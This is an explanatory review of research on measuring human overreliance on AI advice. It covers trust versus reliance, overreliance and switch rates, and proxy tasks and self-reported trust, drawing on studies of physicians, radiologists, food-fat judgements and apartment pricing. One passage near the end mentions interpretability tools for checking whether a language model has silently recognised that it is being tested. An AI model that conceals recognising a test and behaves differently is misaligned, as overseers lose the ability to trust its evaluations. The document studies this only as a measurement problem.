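# Proxy Tasks and Self-Reported Trust in Measuring and Reducing Overreliance on AI

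## What trust and overreliance mean and how studies measure them

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's advice when it is wrong. Engineers and psychologists studied the same failure in autopilots and ship navigation long before people could consult chatbots. It now concerns doctors, programmers, lawyers and people looking up their own symptoms. To measure how often it happens, researchers have to observe people making decisions in tasks where the right answer is known and the AI is sometimes wrong. Many researchers instead ask people how much they trust the system, or give them an artificial task such as predicting what the AI will say, and use the results as a guide to what people would do with real advice.

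*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions alone. They then saw the answer and cited sources of CORA, a system built around a language model (an AI that generates text), and could keep or change their own answer. In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians gave up their right answer in 17 of those 48.

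Reliance is what a person does with advice, whether the advice is good or bad. A physician who drops a correct answer for CORA's wrong one has overrelied. Underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. In the 171 cases where these physicians started out wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer in 110 and rejected it in 61. Appropriate reliance means telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses essentially this definition, though researchers have competing formulas for calculating it. Someone who accepts all advice doesn't meet the definition, even if the AI is usually right, because they aren't distinguishing right advice from wrong.

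### Trust is an attitude, reliance an action

*Trust in automation*, by Lee and See, gives the standard definition of trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Drawing on social psychology, Lee and See argue that beliefs about a system shape a person's attitude towards it, which shapes their intention to use it, which may or may not lead to action. They write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". For example, an operator may trust the automation but be too busy to switch it on, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

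High trust in a system is a mistake only when it exceeds what the system can do. Lee and See call this overtrust, and they call the match between trust and capability calibration. CORA correctly answered 86.4% of the questions in the pool from which Chanda and colleagues drew their sample. Physicians answered 70.8% correctly on their own and 82.6% after seeing CORA's answers. Some of that gain may have come from reconsidering their answers, since no group did so without CORA. Still, a physician who reported a good deal of trust in CORA would have had decent grounds for it, so a trust score is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the system is.

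Even a doctor with perfectly calibrated trust, who knows that the AI is right about six times in seven, may not know whether a particular answer is wrong. The physicians used the citations as a clue. When they judged that at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer, they abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. This comparison is based on few cases and on the physicians' own ratings of the sources, not on an experimental manipulation. But it suggests that the damage depends on how convincing a particular piece of advice looks, which a general question about trust would not measure.

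Low trust and heavy reliance can also go together. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students who thought poorly of AI's accuracy but used it heavily because it was always available and nobody would judge them for asking. They trusted their teaching assistants more but consulted them less. One student called AI "terrible at math" and added, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Eight interviews can show that this combination exists and why, but not how common it is.

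*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which students discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant. For one group, the assistant argued for the wrong answer on four questions in a row, and the students learned the correct answer each time. The fifth question was the one they had felt least sure about. These students rated the assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them followed its advice on that last question. The question had only two options, so the assistant's four straight errors gave students some reason to choose the option it argued against. The 61% measures reliance, not overreliance, because the final advice could be right or wrong. The students also rated the assistant after learning the result of the fifth question, which they did not know when they decided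 whether to follow its advice.

Surveys suggest the same on a much larger scale, but they provide weaker evidence about behaviour. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a 47-country study, found that 46% of people were willing to trust AI systems while 66% used AI regularly, according to a summary by KPMG (2025), a partner in the research. The same summary reports that 66% rely on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy. This last figure is self-reported, and nobody observed how often the unchecked output was wrong.

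### Counting accepted wrong advice

The simplest measure of overreliance takes only the occasions on which the AI was wrong:

**overreliance rate = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice given**

If a radiologist reads 40 mammograms with an AI that gives 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones, and accepts all the right suggestions and 9 of the wrong ones, the overreliance rate is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%. Overall agreement with the AI, here 37 out of 40, is a poor substitute because it would look much the same for an excellent reader working with an excellent system. The overreliance rate is also insufficient alone, because it can make a reader who rejects all advice look skilled. A colleague who ignores the AI altogether has an overreliance rate of zero, but an underreliance rate (right suggestions rejected divided by all right suggestions) of 100%, after rejecting all 28 correct suggestions.

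The proportions in this example come from the experiment in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, where Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions from a supposed AI system and made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong on purpose. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The inexperienced group therefore gave wrong ratings about 80% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, but this is only an upper limit on their overreliance rate. Some of their wrong ratings may have differed from the AI's suggestion, and they might have made some of the same mistakes without it.

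That last possibility is a problem for any study in which people see the advice from the start. If a doctor and an AI both name the wrong disease, researchers count the doctor's answer as accepted wrong advice, even though the AI may not have influenced it. The usual remedy is a decide-first protocol, in which people answer alone, see the advice, and may then revise their answer, as the physicians did with CORA. Researchers can then calculate a switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. To measure overreliance, they must calculate this rate separately for cases in which the AI was wrong. For numerical estimates, they can record how far the person moves toward the AI's answer. Someone who guesses 40, sees the AI's estimate of 60, and settles on 50 has moved halfway.

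### Decisions, proxy tasks and self-reports

All of these figures come from observing people's choices in an actual decision task, where they decide for themselves and may use or ignore the AI. The two common substitutes are proxy tasks and subjective measures. A proxy task replaces the real decision with an artificial task, most often predicting the AI's output. A subjective measure is a person's rating of their own state or opinion, such as trust, preference, understanding, mental effort or confidence.

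Much of the thinking about substitute measures grew out of research on explainable AI, which tries to show users why a system gave its answer. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) criticized the field for judging explanations largely by the rule that you know a good one when you see it. They proposed sorting evaluations by how closely they resemble real use.

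- **Application-grounded evaluation** uses real people on the real task: doctors diagnosing patients, say, with the explanation judged by whether it leads to better diagnoses. A shortened version of the task still qualifies if domain experts carry it out.
- **Human-grounded evaluation** keeps the people and simplifies the task. Participants can be members of the public. They might choose the better of two explanations, or do "forward simulation", in which they see an input and an explanation and have to work out what the model will output.
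- **Functionally grounded evaluation** involves no people. The researcher scores the model on some formal property that supposedly makes it easy to understand, such as how few features it uses.

Choosing the better explanation is a self-report of preference and forward simulation is a prediction task, so both popular substitutes are human-grounded evaluations. The term "proxy tasks" can be confusing because it has two meanings. Doshi-Velez and Kim use it for evaluation without people, while *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses it for tasks in which people simulate the AI's decisions. Research on overreliance needs the second meaning because overreliance is something people do.

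In forward simulation, participants predict the model's output, and a prediction that matches it is scored as correct even when the output is wrong. A participant who foresees that the AI will misdiagnose a patient gets full marks, but the score doesn't measure whether they would follow that misdiagnosis when treating the patient. Foreseeing an error could help a person reject it, but only if they also recognise it as an error. Buçinca and colleagues add that a prediction task obliges people to study the AI, whereas someone making a decision can glance at the recommendation and move on. They also doubt self-reports. In their own experiment on judging the fat content of food, people gave higher trust ratings to the explanations with which they caught fewer of the AI's errors.

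Money and access to participants are major reasons researchers use substitutes. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that studies with members of the public draw on a bigger pool and avoid the expense of paying highly trained experts, and that even ordinary studies with human participants take time and need ethical approval. Buçinca and colleagues criticize the substitutes but acknowledge that realistic experiments are expensive and could slow the field down. Experts are scarce even in studies that observe decisions, with novices used in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

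Overreliance is also hard to measure because good systems are seldom wrong. Chanda and colleagues collected 736 decisions from practising physicians, but only 48 involved a correct physician facing incorrect advice, so their estimates of harmful reliance are imprecise. Researchers can instead simulate an AI by scripting its advice, which lets them control when it is wrong, but the scripted errors may not resemble those of a real system.

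Sometimes there is no right answer to compare the AI's advice with. A person who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job, for example, may follow advice that can't be marked wrong. Prediction tasks avoid this problem because the AI's output is always available for checking, and trust questionnaires don't need a right answer. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) propose judging reliance on advice that has no right answer by whether the person reached their goal and how they fared afterwards. They also point out that acceptance is harder to define for long written answers, since a user may adopt an AI's reasoning but reject its recommendation, or the reverse.

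In a recent paper, Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measuring overreliance becomes more necessary as language models improve, because the remaining errors are harder to detect amid convincing output, while law and society will still call for human oversight. They respond to the objection that there is little evidence of widespread harm by saying that valid methods for finding it have been partly lacking. This is a fair argument for developing such methods, but it doesn't show that overreliance is common. Measurements are needed to establish whether it is.

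Any substitute then faces two tests, and passing one is no guarantee of passing the other.

One question is whether self-reported trust or performance on a proxy task predicts overreliance. Researchers can compare people to see whether those who report more trust also accept more wrong advice, or compare designs to see whether the explanation that scores best on a proxy task also leads people to accept fewer errors in real decisions. A developer choosing an interface mostly needs the comparison between designs.

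The second question is whether using the measure reduces overreliance. Answering it requires comparing people who make decisions with and without the measure, ideally assigned at random. A questionnaire might identify overreliant doctors accurately without making them any less overreliant. Requiring people to give their own answer before seeing the AI's might protect them from bad advice even if nobody analysed those first answers. Buçinca and colleagues' paper, probably the best-known study of proxy tasks and self-reports, is about prediction. They warned researchers about how AI systems are evaluated, and did not propose proxy tasks or self-reports as ways to make people rely less on wrong advice.

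## The food-fat experiments: predicting the AI's answer or deciding with its help

Anyone can try to judge how much fat is on a plate of food, so the task is convenient for checking whether proxy tasks and ratings lead to the same conclusions as real decisions. Buçinca and colleagues ran two online experiments with the same 24 photographs of food and the same two ways of explaining an AI's answers. Participants in one experiment predicted what the AI would say, and participants in the other answered the question themselves with the AI's help. The two groups differed in which kind of explanation they trusted more.

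### Two tasks built from the same plates

For each plate, a simulated AI answered whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients. Buçinca and colleagues scripted its answers so that it was right on 18 of the 24 plates (75%) and misidentified the food on the other six. It mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon on one plate, and churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce on another.

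One version of the AI showed four photographs of other plates that it had classed as similar. The paper calls these examples inductive explanations, because participants had to work out what the plates had in common and draw a conclusion about the fat. The other version listed the main ingredients it had recognised. The paper calls these lists deductive explanations, because participants could apply what they knew about each ingredient to the plate shown. Each participant who saw explanations got examples for 12 plates and ingredient lists for the other 12, in an order that varied between participants. The errors came at fixed points in the sequence, three in each half.

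In the proxy task, participants saw the photograph, the explanation and the plate's true fat content, and had to predict the AI's decision. The researchers supplied the true figure to measure how well people understood the AI, not how much they knew about nutrition. If the plate held apples and beets but the explanation listed avocados and bacon, a good predictor would expect the AI to overestimate the fat. The researchers recruited 200 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They excluded 17 based on their answers to common-sense questions, such as the colour of the sky, and analysed the remaining 183.

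The actual decision task used 102 of 113 people recruited in the same way. They had to give their own answer and did not see the true fat content. Eighteen worked without any AI, 19 saw the AI's recommendation with no explanation, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations, so only those 65 could compare the two styles. In both experiments, people who saw explanations rated their agreement with the statement "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food" from 1 to 5, and at the end they chose between the two versions.

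### The reversal in trust

The table compares the main results. "Correct" means matching the AI's answer in the proxy task and the truth in the decision task.

| | Predicting, with examples | Predicting, with ingredients | Deciding, with examples | Deciding, with ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Trusted this version more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
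| Preferred this version | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Share correct, all plates | 0.64 | 0.64 | about 0.74 | about 0.73 |
| Share correct when the AI was wrong | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.48 |

Participants in the proxy task were in effect predicting their own preference. They said which version they would rather work with if they had to evaluate the fat content of food, and 62% chose the version with examples. Of the people who then evaluated it, 63% preferred the version with ingredients.

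These are modest majorities. The trust gaps are 0.15 and 0.24 of a point on a five-point scale, and about a third of the deciders still trusted the example version more. But chance is a poor explanation for the reversal, because the gaps run in opposite directions and each is statistically significant in its own experiment. The total swing of 0.39 points is a little over three times its standard error (how much such a figure typically varies from sample to sample), as calculated from the printed test statistics.

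Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with an almost identical setup and report that the same main results were significant. They give no separate figures for the repeats, so readers cannot tell whether the gaps were as large the second time.

### Accuracy, and what the prediction scores missed

Participants predicted the AI's answers equally well with both kinds of explanation. A developer who had only the prediction scores would have called it a draw. The overall scores in the decision task would have led to the same conclusion, because the difference there was not significant either. (The figures of 0.74 and 0.73 in the table are not printed in the paper but follow from its results for right and wrong advice.)

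The difference appears only on the plates where the AI was wrong. On those plates, people who saw examples answered correctly 63% of the time, significantly more than the 48% for people who saw ingredients. When the AI was right, the figures were 78% and 81%, which were not significantly different. Because the AI was right on three quarters of the plates, the small deficit there nearly cancelled the large advantage on the rest. The prediction scores for the AI's errors were almost equal, at 0.40 and 0.41, so they did not reveal this advantage. This mismatch is evidence against proxy tasks that is more relevant to overreliance than the reversal in trust, though Buçinca and colleagues describe the contrast in performance as less pronounced.

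The tied prediction scores may not generalise to a better prediction task. Participants could have scored 75% by ignoring the explanations and always predicting that the AI would give the correct answer, which they could read off the true fat content, but they scored 64%. On the plates the AI misread, about 60% of their predictions were that it would answer correctly. So they neither followed the easy strategy consistently nor read the explanations well, and the task may have been too blunt to detect a real difference between two explanations.

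A common defence of prediction tasks is that explanations that fail to help people predict the AI are unlikely to help them decide. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats prediction as a minimal requirement for this reason and uses it as the main measure, while accepting that the results need not carry over to decisions. In the food experiments, people who predicted the AI's answers with explanations scored well below what they could have reached by ignoring the explanations, yet people making decisions were more accurate with explanations than with recommendations alone. This isn't a clean counterexample, because the 2026 paper limits its rule to tasks in which people have no prior knowledge or visual intuition to draw on, and everybody knows something about food. But it does suggest that the limit matters, and that a developer who uses prediction tasks to screen explanations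 of familiar material could throw out useful ones.

### How much of the error was overreliance

Because the question had only two answers, anyone who got it wrong when the AI was wrong had given the AI's answer. The overreliance rate is therefore the error rate on those questions, which was 37% with examples and 52% with ingredients. Each of the 65 participants saw three wrong recommendations in each style, or 195 per style in total. They accepted roughly 72 with examples and 101 with ingredients, so the average participant accepted about 0.5 more wrong recommendations with ingredients than with examples.

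The same arithmetic gives total reliance, which counts right and wrong advice together. People agreed with the ingredient version on about 74% of plates and with the example version on about 68%. They trusted the ingredient version more and followed it more, as Lee and See's account of trust would lead one to expect.

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether trust and preference predict how well people perform with an AI, and when the AI was wrong, the ratings favoured the worse design. But overreliance is narrower than performance. A researcher would have been wrong to treat the higher trust rating in the decision task as a sign of quality, but right to treat it as a sign of more overreliance. With only two designs, a rating has an even chance of ordering them correctly by luck, so this is weak evidence either way about whether trust predicts overreliance.

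In the proxy task, the predictors put more trust in the version with examples, which was also the version that helped the deciders catch more errors. A developer who shipped the version the predictors trusted more would therefore have ended up with less overreliance than one who shipped the version the deciders trusted more.

The 52% also overstates how much harm the AI did. People who worked without AI got only 46% of the plates right, slightly worse than chance, so many of the wrong answers that matched the AI's would probably have been wrong anyway. Buçinca and colleagues did not use a decide-first protocol, so we can't tell how many.

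People who received wrong advice along with examples were right 63% of the time, surprisingly well above the 46% for people who received no advice. The most likely reason is the yes-or-no format. Someone who notices that the AI has confused churros with fries can reject its answer and be left with the correct one, without knowing anything about the fat in churros. If a question had several possible answers, rejecting the AI's answer would not reveal the correct one. The comparison with the group without AI is also rough, because that group had only 18 members. The comparison between the two styles is more reliable because the same 65 people used both.

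### Mental effort as the explanation

Buçinca and colleagues explain their results by noting that people have to study the AI to predict its answer, but not to make a decision with its help. People tend to avoid mental effort when they can, so a task that requires it may give a false picture of what they do when they have the choice.

The predictors found the ingredient lists harder to use, rating their mental demand at 2.94 out of 5, against 2.79 for the examples, and 61% said the ingredient version took more thinking. This may be why they preferred the examples, since they had to work through the explanations to predict the AI's answer. People deciding with the AI's help could skip that work, and the researchers suspect they found the ingredient lists too demanding to check and accepted the recommendation. They may also have taken the more demanding explanation as a sign of a more competent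 AI.

The experiments do not test this story, though it is plausible. The researchers asked about mental demand only in the proxy task, so there is no evidence that people deciding with the AI's help found the ingredient lists demanding, or that they skipped them. For the story to hold, these people must also have noticed the lists enough to be impressed by them, since their trust was higher than that of people who saw no explanation (3.68 against 3.17), yet not read them closely enough to see that the food listed was not the food on the plate. People may well behave like that, but showing it would require evidence of where they looked and for how long.

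Experiments that deliberately varied effort give better evidence that it matters. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations did not change overreliance in easy mazes, but in hard ones, where checking the AI's explanation saved a lot of work, people who had explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who had only the AI's answer. Making the explanations easier to follow and paying more for correct answers each reduced overreliance further.

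Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right. They give the example of estimating the calories in a meal from a photograph, which takes about as much effort as adding up the calories of the ingredients an AI lists. If so, people have little reason to use the list. The experiments support the effort account of decisions, but they included no prediction task, so they don't explain why predicting and deciding produced opposite ratings.

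Fok and Weld (2023) offer a competing view in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that explanations improve decisions only as far as they let a person verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer without letting a person check it. They list the food-fat study among the many in which explanations did not allow verification and people with AI help did not outperform the AI alone. The second point is certainly right, since deciders with explanations were correct on 74% of plates and the AI was correct on 75%.

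The first part fits less well. Neither kind of explanation proves how much fat is on a plate, but both let an attentive person see whether the AI has recognised the food. Comparing a photograph with four others may be quicker than comparing it with a list of words. Fok and Weld allow for degrees of verification, so they could explain the advantage of examples without assuming that people were reluctant to think.

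The two accounts predict different effects from making people pay attention. If people are reluctant to think about the AI's explanations, attention should help with almost any explanation, but if the explanation contains too little to check, attention won't help. There is evidence for both accounts. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), a later paper also led by Buçinca, found that designs that made people think before accepting advice reduced overreliance. It treats this as support for the reluctance account of the food results, and describes a proxy task as a strong form of cognitive forcing that is likely to make human performance look better than it would be in real decisions.

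In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) had 26 people judge incomes or guess professions with an AI's help while thinking aloud, which should have kept them engaged. When the AI was wrong, participants did worse than they had on their own if its explanation showed how much each feature had counted, but about as well if it showed two similar past cases. Chen and colleagues conclude that disengagement cannot be the only cause of overreliance, because some explanations give even an attentive person little help in spotting a mistake.

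Both accounts probably describe something real. Buçinca's dissertation, *Worker-Centric AI for Decision Support* (2025), starts from the stronger claim that people don't engage with AI support unless a design makes them. The food experiments are consistent with that claim, but they are equally consistent with people looking at the ingredient lists and failing to see what was wrong with them. The experiments also don't establish that examples are the safer kind of explanation. Unlike the food examples, the similar cases in the study by Chen and colleagues showed where the AI had previously been wrong. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) found that people identifying birds gave up more correct first answers when the AI's advice came with example images than when it came without explanation.

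### Other differences between the two experiments

The two groups differed in several ways besides whether they predicted the AI's answer or made decisions with its help, so that difference may not explain the reversal. The most serious of the other differences is that the predictors knew the true fat content.

Someone deciding whether a plate of food is fatty may want a list of its ingredients, which someone who already has the answer doesn't need. So the participants who decided with the AI's help may have favoured the ingredient version because it gave them useful information, regardless of the effort involved. Consistent with this, 68% of them said the ingredient version was more helpful. Effort and usefulness could both have played a part, and the experiment's design cannot separate their effects.

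The predictors' ratings are evidence against another possible explanation, that knowing the truth made the AI's mistakes with ingredients look sillier and so lowered trust in that version. After each plate, the predictors said whether the AI had based its decision on appropriate examples or ingredients. On the plates it misread, they said yes 47% of the time for examples and 50% for ingredients, even though they could see the true fat content. The difference is well within chance.

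The two experiments also differed in smaller ways. The deciders saw the AI's recommendation before answering, while the predictors had to guess it. The predictors rated their trust after each block of 12 plates, and the deciders after every four. The predictors earned $2 for a session that averaged seven minutes, and the deciders $5 for one that averaged ten. Buçinca and colleagues also recruited for each experiment separately instead of randomly assigning one pool of people to the two tasks, so the groups may have differed from the start. None of these differences seems likely to reverse a preference by itself. But the replication used nearly the same setup, so although it makes chance a less likely explanation, it can't rule out that these differences contributed to the result.

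A small piece of evidence favours the researchers' account. Eleven people did the decision task in person while thinking aloud, without being told the true fat content, and eight preferred the examples, as the predictors had. A proper test would randomly assign people to predict or to decide and hide the true fat content from both groups. If the reversal still appeared, knowing the right answer could not be its cause.

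### When ratings and accuracy agreed

Deciders who saw explanations of either kind trusted the AI more than those who saw only recommendations (3.56 against 3.17), found it more helpful, and made more accurate decisions (74% correct against 68%). In this case, a developer who used the trust ratings to decide whether to include explanations would have chosen the more accurate option.

This agreement is less reassuring because the AI was right far more often than people were on their own, so almost anything that led them to accept more of its advice would have raised their scores. A participant who accepted all of its advice would have scored 75%. The rise from 68% to 74% could therefore have come from better judgement or from accepting the AI's advice more often. Buçinca and colleagues report accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong only for the two kinds of explanation, so their results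 do not show whether adding explanations raised or lowered overreliance.

The statistics behind this comparison are also weaker than they look. The group without explanations had 19 people, and the accuracy test treats each person's 24 answers as if they came from different people. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the paper overstates the statistical significance. The tests comparing trust and accuracy between the two kinds of explanation do not have this problem, because they count each of the 65 participants once.

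These comparisons between designs show that people accepted more errors, on average, with the design that had the higher average trust, but not that the people who trusted it most were the ones who accepted those errors. The averages could be the same even if the 65% who trusted the ingredient version more had caught more of its mistakes than everyone else. Each person also saw only three wrong recommendations in each style, too few to measure an individual's overreliance with any precision. The abstract's statement that subjective measures did not predict performance is therefore best read as a finding about two explanations of food, not about whether a questionnaire can identify an overreliant person.

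Chen and colleagues come a little closer to the individual question. Of the 11 people in their study who preferred explanations based on features, seven made better decisions with examples. They may have misjudged what helps them, but examples worked better for the group as a whole, so most people would be expected to do better with them whatever they preferred. A person's preference would have helped a designer choose which explanation to give that person only if the ten who preferred examples had gained more from them than the other 11 did.

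## Prediction tasks in other studies of explained models

The food experiments covered one topic and had different people do the predicting and the deciding. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger test in which the same people did both. Across four experiments, 3,800 people recruited on Mechanical Turk estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

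### Predicting a model's price, then setting one's own

The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed dollar amount and adds up the results. The researchers presented it in four versions, using either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and showing people either the dollar amounts (a "clear" model) or only the final price (a "black box"). All four versions gave the same price on typical apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

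The first experiment had 1,250 participants, of whom 252 worked without a model. The others practised on ten apartments and then went through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what price the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated what the apartment had sold for. The guess is a proxy task, and the estimate is the actual decision. The table shows average results for the ten typical apartments, whose mean sale price was about $1.2 million.

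| Version of the model | Error in guessing the model's price | Gap between own price and the model's | Error in own price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Clear, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Black box, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Black box, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |

People were best at predicting the output of the clear two-feature model, as the researchers had expected. The researchers also expected people to follow this model more closely than the black box with eight features, but found no significant difference. Following it more closely would have helped people, because the model was more accurate than they were. The best and worst versions were $129,000 apart on the prediction task but only $16,000 apart in the accuracy of people's own prices. In the food experiments,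 by contrast, two explanations had tied prediction scores but led people to accept different numbers of errors.

For these typical apartments, people mostly underrelied on the model. People without it were off by $331,000. Those who had it did better, but would have done better still by copying its predicted price.

To study overreliance, the researchers used a flaw in the model, which added $350,000 to the price for every bathroom. The last two apartments in the session had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model priced it far too high. People with a clear model valued it at about $1.43 million on average and people with a black box at about $1.3 million, so those who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the model's mistake less. A second experiment, with 750 new people and all prices divided by ten, gave much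 the same results.

Nobody could have foreseen this from the prediction scores, because the clear versions included both the easiest and the hardest model to predict. On average, people who saw the clear versions still stayed closer to the inflated price.

The prediction task may also have affected the decisions. Participants' predictions of the model's price stayed on the screen while they set their own, so those who had correctly predicted an inflated price could still see it. Participants with a black-box model wrongly assumed that it would account for the odd layout, and predicted lower prices. In the third experiment, 1,000 participants did not predict the model's price, and priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. Those with a clear model were then no worse at correcting its mistakes than those with a black box.

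The fourth experiment, with 800 people, had neither the guessing nor the independent first answers, and the difference reappeared. People valued the three-bathroom apartment at $1.43 million with the clear model and $1.32 million with the black box. Anchoring on a guess therefore can't be the whole explanation. When a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual, both groups valued it at $1.27 million. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra detail in the clear model drew people's attention away from the apartment. That fits the results, though they did not record where people looked or what they were thinking.

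This is much stronger evidence than the food study that prediction tasks and decisions can produce different results, because the samples are larger. The finding about transparency is narrower, because it concerns only members of the public, a simple regression and a few unusual apartments.

### How a simulatability test works

Some of the trouble with prediction tasks could come from poor design, such as the food task's shortcut of always predicting that the AI would be right. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, set out to close such shortcuts in a test of simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's output on new inputs. Their basic version has four steps:

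1. Participants study 16 examples, each with the correct answer and the model's answer.
2. Without looking back, they predict the model's answers to 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predict the model's answers to the same new inputs again.

The improvement between the two rounds of prediction is the estimated effect of the explanations, although seeing the examples again could also improve predictions. The explanations accompany only the study examples, so they can't reveal the model's answers on the new inputs. The model is wrong on half of the new inputs, so a participant who always predicts the correct answer scores only 50%.

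In a second version, called counterfactual simulation, participants see an input and the model's answer, then predict its answer to an edited copy of the input. They do this first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one.

Hase and Bansal tested whether five kinds of explanation helped 32 students predict the answers of small classifiers of the time, which judged film reviews or estimated from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000. LIME, which lists the features that most influenced an answer, raised the students' accuracy on the census records by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%. Explanations that pointed to a similar known case raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points, from 63%. No other method produced a clear gain in either comparison, but the margins of error were around 10 points, so the test could have missed useful effects.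 Students gave a combination of four methods some of the highest ratings, but it did not clearly improve their predictions.

A well-designed prediction task measures how well people understand a model when they have to focus on it. This is useful, but people may not make the same effort when the model gives them a recommendation.

Prediction is an imperfect measure even of understanding. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify line charts from highlighted regions, which overlapped the part that determined the classification by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Predictions were worse at 70% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Some participants predicted the AI accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. They had presumably picked up a cue that worked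 on these charts and might fail on others.

### Choosing a proxy that matches the use

For some users, predicting the model's output is the real task. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who wants to know which change to the application would alter the AI's recommendation. Counterfactual simulation tests whether a user can work this out. A compliance officer who wants to know whether the AI relied on a feature that the rules forbid needs a different test.

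Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, apply the same reasoning to people who make decisions with an AI's advice. They accept that researchers with limited resources will use simplified tasks, but argue that such a task must preserve what users need in the setting it represents. Someone deciding whether to rely on advice needs to know when the AI is likely to be wrong, and a standard simulatability test doesn't measure whether they can tell. The paper suggests having people judge from the explanation whether an answer is uncertain. Researchers could also calculate whether explanations convey more uncertainty when the model is less certain.

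In the apartment study, this would have meant asking people whether the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment was reliable. A participant who predicted the inflated price exactly and called it reliable would have scored perfectly on the prediction task but failed the new one.

This suggestion seems right about the questions a proxy task should include, but it doesn't address effort. Asking people about uncertainty still makes them think about it, so even a better-matched proxy could make a design look safer than it is. Liao and colleagues present their suggestion as speculation. Their data come from surveys of experts and crowd workers about what makes a good explanation, which did not test whether any proxy predicts decisions.

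Proxies can also be defended when nobody can check the real answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) discusses tools that developers use to explain odd behaviour in language models, for example to find out whether a model has recognised a test without mentioning it in its output. The paper recommends evaluating these tools on questions of the same form whose answers researchers can verify. Success there would not prove that a tool works on questions they cannot verify, but failure would be a bad sign. The paper concedes that the value of such a proxy depends on how much it overlaps with the real use.

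This argument is sound where no better test exists. It is weaker for overreliance, because researchers can usually create decisions with known answers and include some bad advice, as the apartment study did. Personal advice often has no right answer, so the argument is stronger there.

### Scores that involve no people

Scores that a computer can calculate from the explanation alone, or from the explanation and the model, cost even less. Doshi-Velez and Kim called this functionally grounded evaluation. Researchers have proposed many such scores. In *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly describe a review by Timo Speith that found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI in 160 publications. One common type of score compares the explanation with an answer key, for example by checking whether a heatmap covers the object in a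 photograph. Another measures whether the model's output changes when the parts that the explanation marks as important are deleted.

Such scores can be poor predictors of how well people do. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) compared three heatmap scores with the accuracy of people who classified images with an AI's help. The highest correlation was 0.22, and most combinations of heatmap method and image set had correlations between −0.12 and 0.07. The calculation used only images that the AI had classified correctly, so it concerns how people handle good advice and does not directly measure overreliance.

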